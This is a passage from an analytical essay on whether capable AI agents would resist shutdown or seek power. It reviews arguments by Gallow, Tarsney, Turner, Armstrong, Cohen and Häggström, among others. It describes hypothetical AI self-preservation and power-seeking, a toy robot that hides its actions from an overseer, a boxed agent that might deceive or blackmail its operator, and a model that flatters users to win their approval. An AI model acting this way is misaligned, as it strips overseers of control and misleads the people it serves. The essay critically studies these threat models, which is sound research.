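Another difficulty is that the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the shutdown state with a large network of connected states called Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, and does nothing there except, say, count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. At our fork, having nine harmless end states on the left instead of one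 would reverse the odds, and the agent would go left three times in four. If we accept this reasoning, building a Dreamland would be an easy way to make machines safe. One could object that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but then we can no longer draw conclusions from the number of states.

The reply is surely right about the chess robot, which gives the same value to every state without chess, however many there are. But then the robot avoids being switched off because it wins no games while it is off. That argument doesn't depend on counting states, so Dreamland does not affect it. The objection does weaken the generalization from this robot to most possible agents.

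### What random desires make likely

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines that step more generally. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices Sia would be more likely to make than chance alone would predict.

Gallow thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to have to what it would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he doesn't plan to try to make it, because he values the money less than the time it would take, and he might fail. Similarly, if Sia's only desire is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources first would delay the milk.

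An agent with random desires that makes a single choice between two acts with different expected results is equally likely to prefer either one. Suppose Sia can let herself be switched off or stay on, and this one choice settles everything that follows. She is as likely to prefer one as the other, because her desires range over whole ways the world might be, including those without her in it. Our fork would also give even odds if each path led to one end state. The right-hand path was preferred more often because it led to a further choice, and Gallow does find a bias towards acts that allow more choices later.

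Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that leave less to chance. The second bias arises because the expected value of a gamble is an average of several random numbers, so it usually falls somewhere in the middle, where the best of many options seldom is. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources as such, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

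In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the older claim. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the position improves the agent's chances in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Tarsney thinks that, with some idealisation, survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a dead agent can bring about only one result, which a living agent can usually also get by doing nothing.

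This is a good argument that being alive is useful, but it doesn't quite answer Gallow. An agent deciding whether to resist its owner has to compare all the consequences of resisting, including a fight it might lose, with all the consequences of giving in. Resisting and then doing nothing may not lead to the same result as giving in at the start. Tarsney acknowledges that most choices involve such trade-offs and that his strict comparisons therefore rarely apply to real options.

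He also proves that no complete ranking by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another option lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals, which are assumed to be unknown.

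Tarsney thinks the argument is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost at will. Most agents would find that tempting unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to try for it. In a world of many rivals, where even the strongest can't hope for this much power, he thinks we might learn relatively little from convergence. Bostrom's own qualifications about technology and opponents suggest a similar limit.

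*The Veto Variable* (2026), another reply to Gallow, derives an incentive against human override from assumptions about an agent's persistence, without assuming any distribution of goals. But it concedes that we can't make a prediction from an incentive's direction without knowing its size. The shutdown arithmetic could give a size because it specified the agent's goal, the risk of shutdown and what the agent would lose by preventing it.

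### Six blocks in a hole

Designers don't pick goals at random, but even a slightly wrong goal may be dangerous. In 2015 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, described a small example. Jaan Tallinn, an entrepreneur who funds work on AI risk, had suggested a toy model of the AI control problem that would avoid loaded words such as "consciousness" and "autonomy".

Armstrong's model is a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares in which an agent moves step by step. A robot can push six blocks around, and its designers want it to push one of them into a hole. It receives a reward of 1 at the end if the hole contains at least one block, however many there are, and loses a tiny amount of reward with each step. A simple overseer monitors the hole through a camera and switches the robot off as soon as the camera shows a block there.

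The flaw is that the designers built the robot for a noisy environment, so each block in the hole earns the reward with a probability of only 0.99. With *n* blocks, the robot misses the reward only if all *n* fail, so its chance of getting it is 1 − 0.01ⁿ:

One block: 0.99

Two blocks: 0.9999

Six blocks: 1 − 10⁻¹², or 0.999999999999

If the penalty for each step is close to zero, the robot scores highest by getting all six blocks into the hole, although its designers wanted only one there. In that case, an agent that can model its overseer prefers plans that the overseer does not see.

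The robot resembles Bostrom's paperclip maker, which could never be quite sure it had made its 32 clips, and the example has the same weak point. The second block adds 0.0099 to the robot's chance of reward, the third about 0.0001, and the sixth about 10⁻¹⁰. With a penalty of 0.001 for each block, the robot would stop after two. It would push in all six only if the penalty were below about one ten-billionth of the reward. But the overseer doesn't allow even two blocks, so a much less extreme robot would still have a reason to get around it.

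The obvious fix is to deduct something for every extra block, which would easily outweigh such small gains in certainty. Under Armstrong's post, one commenter asked why anyone would give the robot such a bad goal when a good one would have been easy to write. Another called this a trade-off, because an example simple enough to make the problem easy to see is also easy to dismiss. Armstrong's example shows that a tiny error in a goal can set a machine against its overseer, but not how often designers would make such an error in a complicated system, or fail to notice it.

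Two programmers then built a slightly altered version that runs in a web browser. Their agent learns by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action. A simpler method, which keeps a table with an entry for every situation and action, was barely feasible even in a world this small.

Armstrong pointed out that a learner of this kind doesn't need a model of the overseer, because it can learn by trial and error which behaviour is rewarded. One critic replied that somebody would presumably notice what the robot was learning before it got all six blocks in. This is a reasonable answer for a robot that has to practise, since its early attempts will be clumsy and visible. It is less reassuring for an agent that can predict the overseer's reactions without practising.

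### From possible goals to trained systems

Armstrong wrote his robot's reward by hand and treated it as the robot's goal. The theorems likewise start from a reward function and describe the best policy for it. Developers of modern AI instead train a network and then find out how it behaves.

Thorstad argues that we learn little about such a system by counting rearranged rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and if we add blackmail and murder to the list, the great majority of rearrangements favour some crime. But his upbringing did not shuffle his values at random, so the count doesn't show that he narrowly escaped a life of crime. In his 2024 paper he makes a similar point about the designers of AI systems. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and a theorem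 that assumes nothing about them shows at most that they should use some judgment.

Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and answered that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad behaviour. That may well be true, but the theorems aren't about how hard it is to design a reward function.

Turner has changed his mind about how much the theorems matter. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He estimated a chance of about 70% that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years. He also thought he had dealt with the restriction to optimal policies, because his later theorems cover many other ways of making decisions,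 provided that changing some parameter can redirect them towards different outcomes.

In a 2024 memo called *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He now thought "reward" was a misleading name, because it leads people to assume that a trained network wants reward. In training, reward is a number that only controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network.

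The memo is mainly about a different argument, that training will probably produce AI systems that secretly scheme against people, because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. Turner quotes a reply by the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, which uses the example of a network that learns addition from a sample of sums. There are vastly more ways to get the sample right and other sums wrong than to get them all right, so counting would lead one to expect the network to fail on new sums. In practice, networks learn to add, because training strongly favours some solutions over others, which a count of the possibilities leaves out. In a footnote, Turner calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and names his two papers on power-seeking.

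He has also conceded that optimal policies are the wrong thing to study, a point he once resisted. The best possible design for human reproduction would presumably produce babies with enormous amounts of knowledge, but that doesn't help predict what real babies do. He still thinks the theorems reveal something interesting about agents that use an internal utility function to make choices.

Turner's memo sets aside systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents, and that exception could turn out to be large. In the comments, a reader asked about training powerful systems on the outcomes of varied tasks for so long that they learn to pursue particular outcomes in almost any circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, but he didn't think it would obviously end in disaster. "You train for agency, you might well get agency," he wrote. The theorems would matter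 most for such a system if it came to choose by something like a utility function over states of the world. Finding out whether it would do so requires experiments on trained agents.

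## The objection that a game player's goal ends at the edge of the game

Some critics think such experiments are unnecessary for a chess program, because nothing it learns could give it a goal outside chess. They can accept that an agent with plans for the wider world might protect its off switch. But they argue that a chess program's goal concerns only positions on a board, which don't include the switch.

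### Impossible by definition

Responsible Intelligent Systems (REINS), a Utrecht University project led by Jan Broersen, published its version of this objection in an unsigned post on its blog. The post's author had come across Omohundro's paper through a Vox article, searched online for someone making the same criticism, and found nobody.

The author first argues, much as Samuel did in his reply to Wiener, that the goals belong to people because people write the algorithm and define the space it searches. It makes no difference whether the program uses written rules, neural networks or simulated evolution, since these are only ways of finding good strategies within that space. But the author's case doesn't depend on this argument, and the author is willing to adopt what philosophers call the intentional stance, which means describing a thing as if it had beliefs and goals because the description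 is useful.

The objection is that a program's goal has meaning only relative to the search space in which its designers defined it. The author calls it "impossible by definition" for more computing power to lead a chess program to seize resources or torture grandmasters, because these are not strategies in chess.

The objection is right about what a program like Stockfish can choose. Suppose every position allows 30 legal moves. On a computer 27,000 times as fast, a program that examines every line could look three moves further ahead, since 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000, but every extra position it reached would be a chess position. With unlimited computing power, it would search the whole game tree, play perfectly and do nothing else.

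Omohundro's defenders can reply that his robot considers a wider range of actions. The Utrecht author answers that this assumes what it is meant to prove. If someone teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent.

Omohundro concludes that a harmless goal doesn't make a machine safe if the machine can already act outside the game, as his robot can. The drone's owner, for example, would be foolish to assume it is safe because its only goal is to win at chess. Giving the robot actions outside chess from the start would beg the question if Omohundro were arguing instead that chess programs will break out of chess once they are powerful enough.

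The Utrecht author also doubted that anyone could build a machine with a fully general search space, because such a space would have to be infinite along many dimensions at once, including concepts, time and experiences. The REINS project's *Final Report Summary* says that warnings about AI taking over "have no ground", and that the real danger is people overestimating machines and giving them responsibilities they can't handle.

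This part of the objection is weaker now than when it was made, because developers did not have to map out all concepts and experiences. A general agent built on a language model chooses pieces of text one at a time from a fixed vocabulary, and it can take a very wide range of actions once some of that text runs as commands on a computer.

### Many goals that fit the same games

*Chess bots do not have goals* grants that "trying to win" describes a chess program's moves very well, but argues that the phrase misleads people about everything else. After training, the program receives no reward for winning. It doesn't know that successive boards come from the same game. If its opponent makes an illegal move, it doesn't protest or make one in return, and it doesn't look for more games to win.

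The critic states the objection in terms of utility functions, which three simple examples illustrate. The first function assigns 1 to any win, however the program achieves it. The second assigns 1 to a checkmate by legal moves in a game that somebody else has started, and nothing else affects its value. The third is the same as the second but adds 2 if the program is switched off. In training, the program can only make legal moves, and none of these affects the switch, so the same moves are best under all three functions and earn the same reward. But the first function could give the program a reason to resist its owner, the second gives it none, and the third would make it prefer to be switched off. The critic claims that many functions produce behavior that looks like "trying to win" on the board, that few of them still do so in the wider world, and that training has no mechanism for producing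 those few.

Taken alone, the "few" in that claim is a counting argument, and it has the weakness that Turner came to see in his own. Counting the functions that fit the training games doesn't show which one training will produce. The critic's better argument is that any part of the network that dealt with the outside world would use capacity that could otherwise improve its chess, so training should discourage it. A network whose only input is a board also gets no information about the world to learn from. Such a program has no preferences about the world, not even harmless ones.

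The argument is weaker for a system that knows a lot about the world before it is trained to play chess, such as a language model. The critic predicts that a language model could become good at chess without acquiring any desire to win, because training doesn't reward one. At most it might pick up some search routines that are useful elsewhere, or learn to say that it is good at chess. The prediction may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the argument about utility functions. Legal games can't distinguish the three functions for a language model either, and it has the knowledge it would need to act on the first. The rest of its training has to determine which function it gets, if any.

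The critic adds that every training environment is narrow to some extent, because nobody can make one as complex as the real world. One reply in the discussion was that this much complexity may not be necessary. Virtual environments for training AI are already a huge market, and it isn't clear how closely they must match the real world for a system to reach a given level of ability.

### Few outputs or narrow training

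The MIRI employee who answered the essay held that chess programs are safe because somebody could check all their outputs, and the small number of possible moves supports this. A move consists of a starting square and a destination, so there are at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible moves, plus a choice of piece when a pawn reaches the far side. By comparison, a 100-word message from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can take about 10^470 forms.

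On reflection, the critic disagreed and decided that the narrowness of the training matters, regardless of how many outputs the program has. Theorem provers, programs that search for mathematical proofs, are a useful test of this because the number of possible proofs is unlimited. The MIRI employee guessed that the vast majority of theorem provers are basically safe, even under heavy optimisation, though some ways of building one might not be. If that guess is right, a short list of outputs is a convenient way to verify that a program is safe, but a program can be safe without one.

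Part of this dispute is about the word "goal". The critic and the MIRI employee agree that Stockfish does nothing when nobody is playing it, but the critic calls a system goal-oriented only if its utility function has a simple description. The critic argues that "trying to win" does not describe a chess program, because the program ignores the many actions off the board that would help it win, and more intelligence would not change this. The MIRI employee would say that the program tries to win with the few actions it has.

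Suppose an engineer gives a game-playing program a button that takes processor time away from other programs on the same computer. Stockfish would never press it, because its search contains only legal moves. Somebody would have to specify what the button does before the search could consider it. AlphaZero would have no reason to press the button at first, but it would learn to if the engineer resumed training with the button connected and pressing it led to more wins. A general agent might be able to work out what the button was good for by reading a description of it, without extra programming or training.

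The critic is therefore right that being very good at its old actions doesn't by itself lead a program to pursue its goal through new ones. The program needs some way to connect the new actions to winning, which general knowledge can provide.

### Effects that nobody designed

The engineer added the button deliberately, but training can also reward effects that no designer thought of. A chess program's designers describe it in terms of positions and moves, but the computer that runs it also uses memory, time and electricity. If the program happens to use these in a way that raises its score, training may strengthen whatever caused it to do so.

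For example, a program similar to AlphaZero might come to shut down other programs even without a button for doing so. Its search stores the positions it examines in memory. When a computer runs out of memory, the operating system may stop a program to free some, and it doesn't always stop the one responsible. Suppose the network controls how widely the search spreads, and a very wide search early in a game sometimes causes the operating system to stop another program. The search then has more memory and the program plays better for the rest of the game, so training strengthens the habit of searching widely at the start.

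This requires a lot of luck. The network has to control the search, and the benefit has to be large enough to be detectable among the other reasons for winning and losing. AlphaZero as DeepMind built it may well meet neither condition, and a fixed limit on memory would prevent the problem anyway.

Still, the example shows what is wrong with "impossible by definition". Designers can define which moves a program compares, but this doesn't determine everything the computer does while comparing them. The example gives little support to Omohundro's argument, though, because the program affects things outside the game without having any goal there. It has no representation of other programs, wouldn't act to preserve its trick if somebody installed a memory limit, and wouldn't detect that its owner was about to unplug it.

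### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a character, Alexei, whose situation helps explain why a chess program wouldn't notice anything outside its game. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through a screen and acts on only through a controller. Because he isn't in the game, he doesn't have to think about himself when he plans, and nothing that happens there can alter his mind.

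Alexei's counterpart, Emmy, is an embedded agent, meaning that she lives inside the world she is trying to change. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists four ways she differs from him. She has no well-defined channels for input and output. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She can reason about and improve herself. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

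Their formal model of Alexei is AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computer program that might be generating what it observes. It gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program of 10 bits counts four times as much as one of 12. It then rules out the programs that conflict with its observations and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward according to the remaining programs. No real computer could do this. Wyeth and Hutter explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AIXI also assumes nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy.

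AlphaZero is in Alexei's position. It outputs a move and receives a position, and nothing that can happen in a game of chess would stop it or change how it chooses moves. Omohundro's robot must be in Emmy's position, because its plans involve its own off switch and computer.

An agent that stands outside its world can still be dangerous if that world is ours. If somebody connected AIXI to a camera and a motor, it would still reason as Alexei does, but our world would be the game on its screen. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that AIXI would eventually seek unlimited power to control its own reward. AlphaZero also leaves itself out of its model, but people are protected because that model contains nothing except the game.

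The distinction also somewhat complicates Omohundro's argument. The shutdown arithmetic treated the robot like Alexei choosing between two buttons. For Emmy, her own future action is a fact about her world, and she may know it in advance. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, it assigns zero probability to taking the $10, and the usual formula for the expected value of taking the $10 gives 0/0.

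Another version of the agent searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. If it searches long enough, it always takes the $5, because it finds a proof that taking the $10 would get it nothing. The proof is valid because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic anything follows from a false statement.

Researchers have solved part of this problem. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. They prove that for some sequences of actions, it fails to learn even a world that repeats each action back to it. They also prove that it can learn any deterministic world if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Both results assume that an adversary picks the actions, so it remains unknown how well the agent would do if it picked its own. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related problem. The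 usual guarantees about AIXI fail if its environment contains a second AIXI, because AIXI considers only environments that are easier to compute than AIXI itself.

These are real gaps in the theory of how the chess robot would reason, but they are only weak evidence that it couldn't. People are also part of the world they reason about, and they reliably choose $10 over $5.

### A boundary built on purpose

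With Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), Cohen and colleagues tried to give a general agent the kind of boundary that a chess program gets from the rules of chess. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives BoMAI a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses its text to maximize its reward in the current episode and gives no weight to later episodes. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0.

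If an episode has ten steps and the operator leaves after the fourth, BoMAI loses up to 6 points of reward, and nothing the operator then does outside can win them back. The robot that cared only about one game of chess might still have had a reason to seize a nearby computer during the game. BoMAI can't get anything from outside the room in time to use it, so it has no reason to seek power beyond the room.

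That argument shows that meddling with the outside world would be useless to BoMAI. But BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it could come to believe otherwise. In one model of the world, its reward is the number that the operator enters; in another, it is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after the door opens. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit everything BoMAI has seen, just as the three utility functions fit every legal game of chess. If BoMAI believed the second model, it might try to trick the operator into starting some process outside that would change the number.

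Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising memory. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory during an episode starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where the designers choose β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells divide a model's weight by 1,024, and if β is 0.1, they divide it by ten billion. A model that keeps track of outside events during an episode should need more cells than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

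They prove two main results. The first is that, in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor. The mentor chooses BoMAI's actions in some episodes while it is learning, but has to do so less and less often. This result requires the true world and the mentor's true policy to be among the possibilities that BoMAI considers. That makes the design extremely impractical, because BoMAI has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The second result is that from some episode onwards, BoMAI plans only with models in which its reward doesn't depend on anything it causes outside the room. The probability of this approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

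The second result depends on the assumption that any sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind uses more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the world. To see whether this was plausible, Cohen and colleagues looked at a public leaderboard of learning programs and found the smallest network that scored above the median on each task. Tasks with more variables mostly had larger networks. The smallest was 8 units wide for a pendulum with 3 variables, and 400 wide for a walking robot with 24. But a harder version of the walking task also has 24 variables, and its network was 1,600 wide, so something besides the number of variables also matters. The researchers don't claim to have settled the question.

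They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer and that the room leaks no information during an episode. Their proposed room is a glass box surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete. The operator types by blocking laser beams with his body, and if the pressure rises in either vacuum, explosives destroy the whole structure. They consider the operator's job less hazardous than coal mining and think a nation or a large company could afford the setup.

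Even then, the guarantee covers only the long run. For earlier episodes, the researchers argue informally that BoMAI will soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

The guarantee also doesn't make BoMAI honest. It earns reward by convincing the operator, whether or not its answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues don't regard this as dangerous, because people can discover a bad answer and try again. That seems reasonable for a faulty proof, but less so for the design of a drug or a machine, which people might use widely before they found the fault. Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously, since BoMAI's reward doesn't depend on what happens outside and it could threaten to cause damage there. They answer that it could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by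 leaving the room and doing nothing.

The researchers present BoMAI as an exception to the rule that highly capable agents seek power, and it is one if the assumptions hold. It also shows how hard it is to set a boundary once an agent's model includes the rest of the world. BoMAI needs a sealed room and a built-in bias against certain beliefs, whereas the Utrecht author thought that any goal people define came with a boundary. Developers would also have to accept a machine that only answers questions in a locked room, although much of the value of general agents comes from what they do in the outside world.

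### Which game players the objection covers

The objection is sound for Stockfish and AlphaZero, and it would be sound for a similar program that played chess a thousand times better. But that program, like Deep Blue, would be too narrow to count as a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A superintelligence that played chess would also know about computers, owners and switches. One could still argue that it wouldn't care about them, but the argument would have to rest on how people had built or trained it, not on any limit to its knowledge.

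Many real systems fall between these two cases. In the discussion of *Chess bots do not have goals*, one commenter observed that AlphaGo would learn almost nothing about its opponent from a game of Go, whereas GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, had learned to win its users' approval by flattering them. A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings can change the minds of the people who rate it, but no move in Go can change how the players count the score.

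## The objection that general AI will not pursue one simple goal

A chess-playing machine that understood computers, owners and switches could make plans involving much more than the game. Some critics accept this but doubt that a machine with such a broad understanding would go on caring only about chess.

### The orthogonality thesis

The chess robot combines great intelligence with a trivial final goal. According to the orthogonality thesis, such combinations are possible. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent one that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

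Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is less than many philosophers mean by rationality. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a Tuesday, so he prefers agony on a Tuesday to slight pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner and use that skill to schedule painful appointments for Tuesdays. Bostrom argues that the thesis could therefore survive even if there are moral facts that any fully rational being would act on, because a machine might plan superbly without being fully rational in that sense.

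The orthogonality thesis is easy to overstate. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation from the stronger claim that it is about equally likely to come with any of them. The weaker claim is enough for the chess robot to work as an existence proof, but not to predict what real AI will want. Bostrom notes that the thesis is about logical possibility, but he also guessed that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That guess looks doubtful now, since the leading general systems are language models that learned from human writing and discuss values much as people do.

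### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it supports the usual conclusion. They reconstruct the case for risk from two premises:

Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.

Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, the broad ability that people have and a superintelligence would have more of. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one already has. If they are right, the argument is invalid, because the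 conclusion follows only if the word has the same meaning in both premises.

They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If that meaning is general intelligence, it is hard to see why a superintelligence would never question its goals, since people do. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it and let the child win, or may stop the game to deal with something more important.

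If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, proponents of the argument have to explain how the machine becomes dangerous. A chess program is very good at achieving its goal but harmless, because it considers nothing outside the game. Müller and Cannon compare such a system to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders. A general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Omohundro's robot thinks like the general when it turns from chess moves to computing power and electricity. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine that can widen its view this far has no obvious reason to stop before considering whether winning matters.

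They illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, massively improved version of DeepMind's Go program, and a list of fourteen thoughts. People who worry about AI expect the program to have the first four, for example that it can't win at Go if it is turned off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. These people don't expect it to have the other ten, which include "Some things are more important than me winning at Go."

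The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, which argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because otherwise it would lack an ability that people have. But he expects it to keep them because, as Omohundro argued, it would judge any new goal by its present one. For example, a paperclip maximiser would rarely find that switching to preserving ecosystems led to more paperclips.

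There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that cares about ecosystems and can read the paperclip maximiser's code. This machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the same goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser complies. The maximiser would then give up its final goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

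He also denies that the line through AlphaGo+++'s thoughts is arbitrary, because being able to consider a thought is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence will make it less likely to believe so. It can likewise consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If utility means wins at Go, and killing all humans doesn't change the number of wins, then its utility is exactly zero, and the machine would reject the thought as false.

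This seems a good answer to the charge that the argument is invalid. Müller and Cannon show that a general intelligence could examine its goals, but their objection also requires it to replace bad goals with better ones. Some of their ten thoughts contain facts that AlphaGo+++ could know, such as that stabbing people hurts them. Knowing this would affect its plans only if it already cared about pain, or if the pain affected its chances of winning.

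Häggström admits a gap in his argument. A paperclip maximiser would give up its goal if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but he concedes that his argument here is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable goal like maximising paperclips. Even a machine that acted morally might not be safe for people. Müller and Cannon themselves think some arguments favour human extinction as the ethically best outcome, and the machine might find them convincing.

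A bigger limitation is that Häggström's machine begins with one clear final goal and knows exactly what it is. He treats people's habit of trying out different aims as a symptom of confusion, and says that one of the closest human approximations to his machine is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. That is a fair description of a paperclip maximiser, but an AI whose aims were as muddled as ours would have no single standard for rejecting all other aims. The reply therefore defends the claim that the chess robot is possible, but gives no reason to think it more likely.

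### Many aims learned from text

Francis Heylighen thinks that language models are muddled in roughly this way and are more intelligent for it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues from the example of animals. Evolution has given them many separate mechanisms that stand in for natural selection, rather than a way to calculate a single score for their situation. One such mechanism is a dislike of bitterness, which makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill. These mechanisms often conflict. A hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers wanting to lose weight once less hungry. Heylighen regards this inconsistency as useful because it keeps any one concern from taking over.

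Language models learn values from the human writing they are trained to predict, because the words likely to come next depend on the writers' values as well as their knowledge. After the words "Killing innocent people is", a model is far more likely to produce "evil" than "a type of motor sport". Developers strengthen this tendency by training the model on people's ratings of its answers. Heylighen expects a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production to suggest machinery and materials, and he puts the probability that it will suggest human flesh at zero. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learned their knowledge and their values together.

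That conclusion doesn't contradict Bostrom's thesis, which is about what agents are possible, but it does matter for predictions. A system that gets its aims from millions of writers is not much like a robot with one aim, and this is probably the best reason to doubt that the robot resembles today's general AI.

But Heylighen is too confident that the inherited values will be good. He thinks it highly unlikely that the training texts include plans for murder or theft, but he also describes history as full of wars, coups and poisonings, which people have written about extensively. Human writing also has many characters who lie to stay alive. Heylighen gives the example of an AI that tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the boss. He relies on further training to prevent this, which suggests that plausibility alone would not prevent it.

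He also argues that a machine with one overriding goal could not cope with the real world. Even chess has too many possible sequences of moves for any computer to examine, and the world has far more possibilities. A paperclip maximiser that set out to remove every obstacle would have to consider rust, termites, nesting birds, software bugs and meteorites, and how its precautions against each affected the others. Heylighen thinks people and language models avoid this problem because their many values direct them to what is relevant.

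AlphaZero is a counterexample to part of this argument. It is trained for a single aim and can handle the same explosion of possibilities because its network has learned from self-play which moves are worth examining. Chess is much simpler than the world, and human knowledge may be the only practical guide to what matters outside chess. But a machine could use that knowledge without sharing the values of the people who supplied it. The chess robot also doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to work out that somebody is reaching for its switch.

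Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI with many aims would still cause trouble if just one of its preferences were insatiable. This assumes that preferences add up, so that the AI puts whatever the others leave over toward the insatiable one. In Heylighen's account, one preference can veto another, as disgust stops a hungry animal from eating. They disagree partly about whether capable agents come to weigh everything they care about on one scale.

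### Why theorists expected one scale

Omohundro's traveller, who had circular preferences among three cities, wasted only time and fuel, but a dealer could also take money from such an agent. Suppose a machine will pay a cent to exchange a camera for extra memory, another to exchange the memory for a faster processor, and a third to exchange the processor for the original camera. After these trades, it has the same camera and three cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump. Many theorists expect, as Omohundro does, that capable agents would rid themselves of such preferences.

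A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s connects consistency with utility. It concerns an agent that chooses between gambles and meets four conditions:

- It can compare any two gambles, even if only to find them equally good.
- Its preferences never go round in a circle.
- No outcome is so good or bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- If it prefers one gamble to another, it still does after the same third gamble replaces an equal share of both.

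Such an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. If money pumps push capable agents towards these conditions, it seems to follow that a superintelligence will be a utility maximiser, like Omohundro's robot.

Rohin Shah answered in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that the theorem implies much less than people thought, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser if its utility function assigns 1 to the exact history of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history. Even the machine with the camera could be maximising the number of trades it makes. We therefore can't predict what an agent will do from the fact that it maximises utility, unless we also know something about its utility function. The argument for danger requires that the agent care about outcomes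 in the world, which the theorem doesn't establish.

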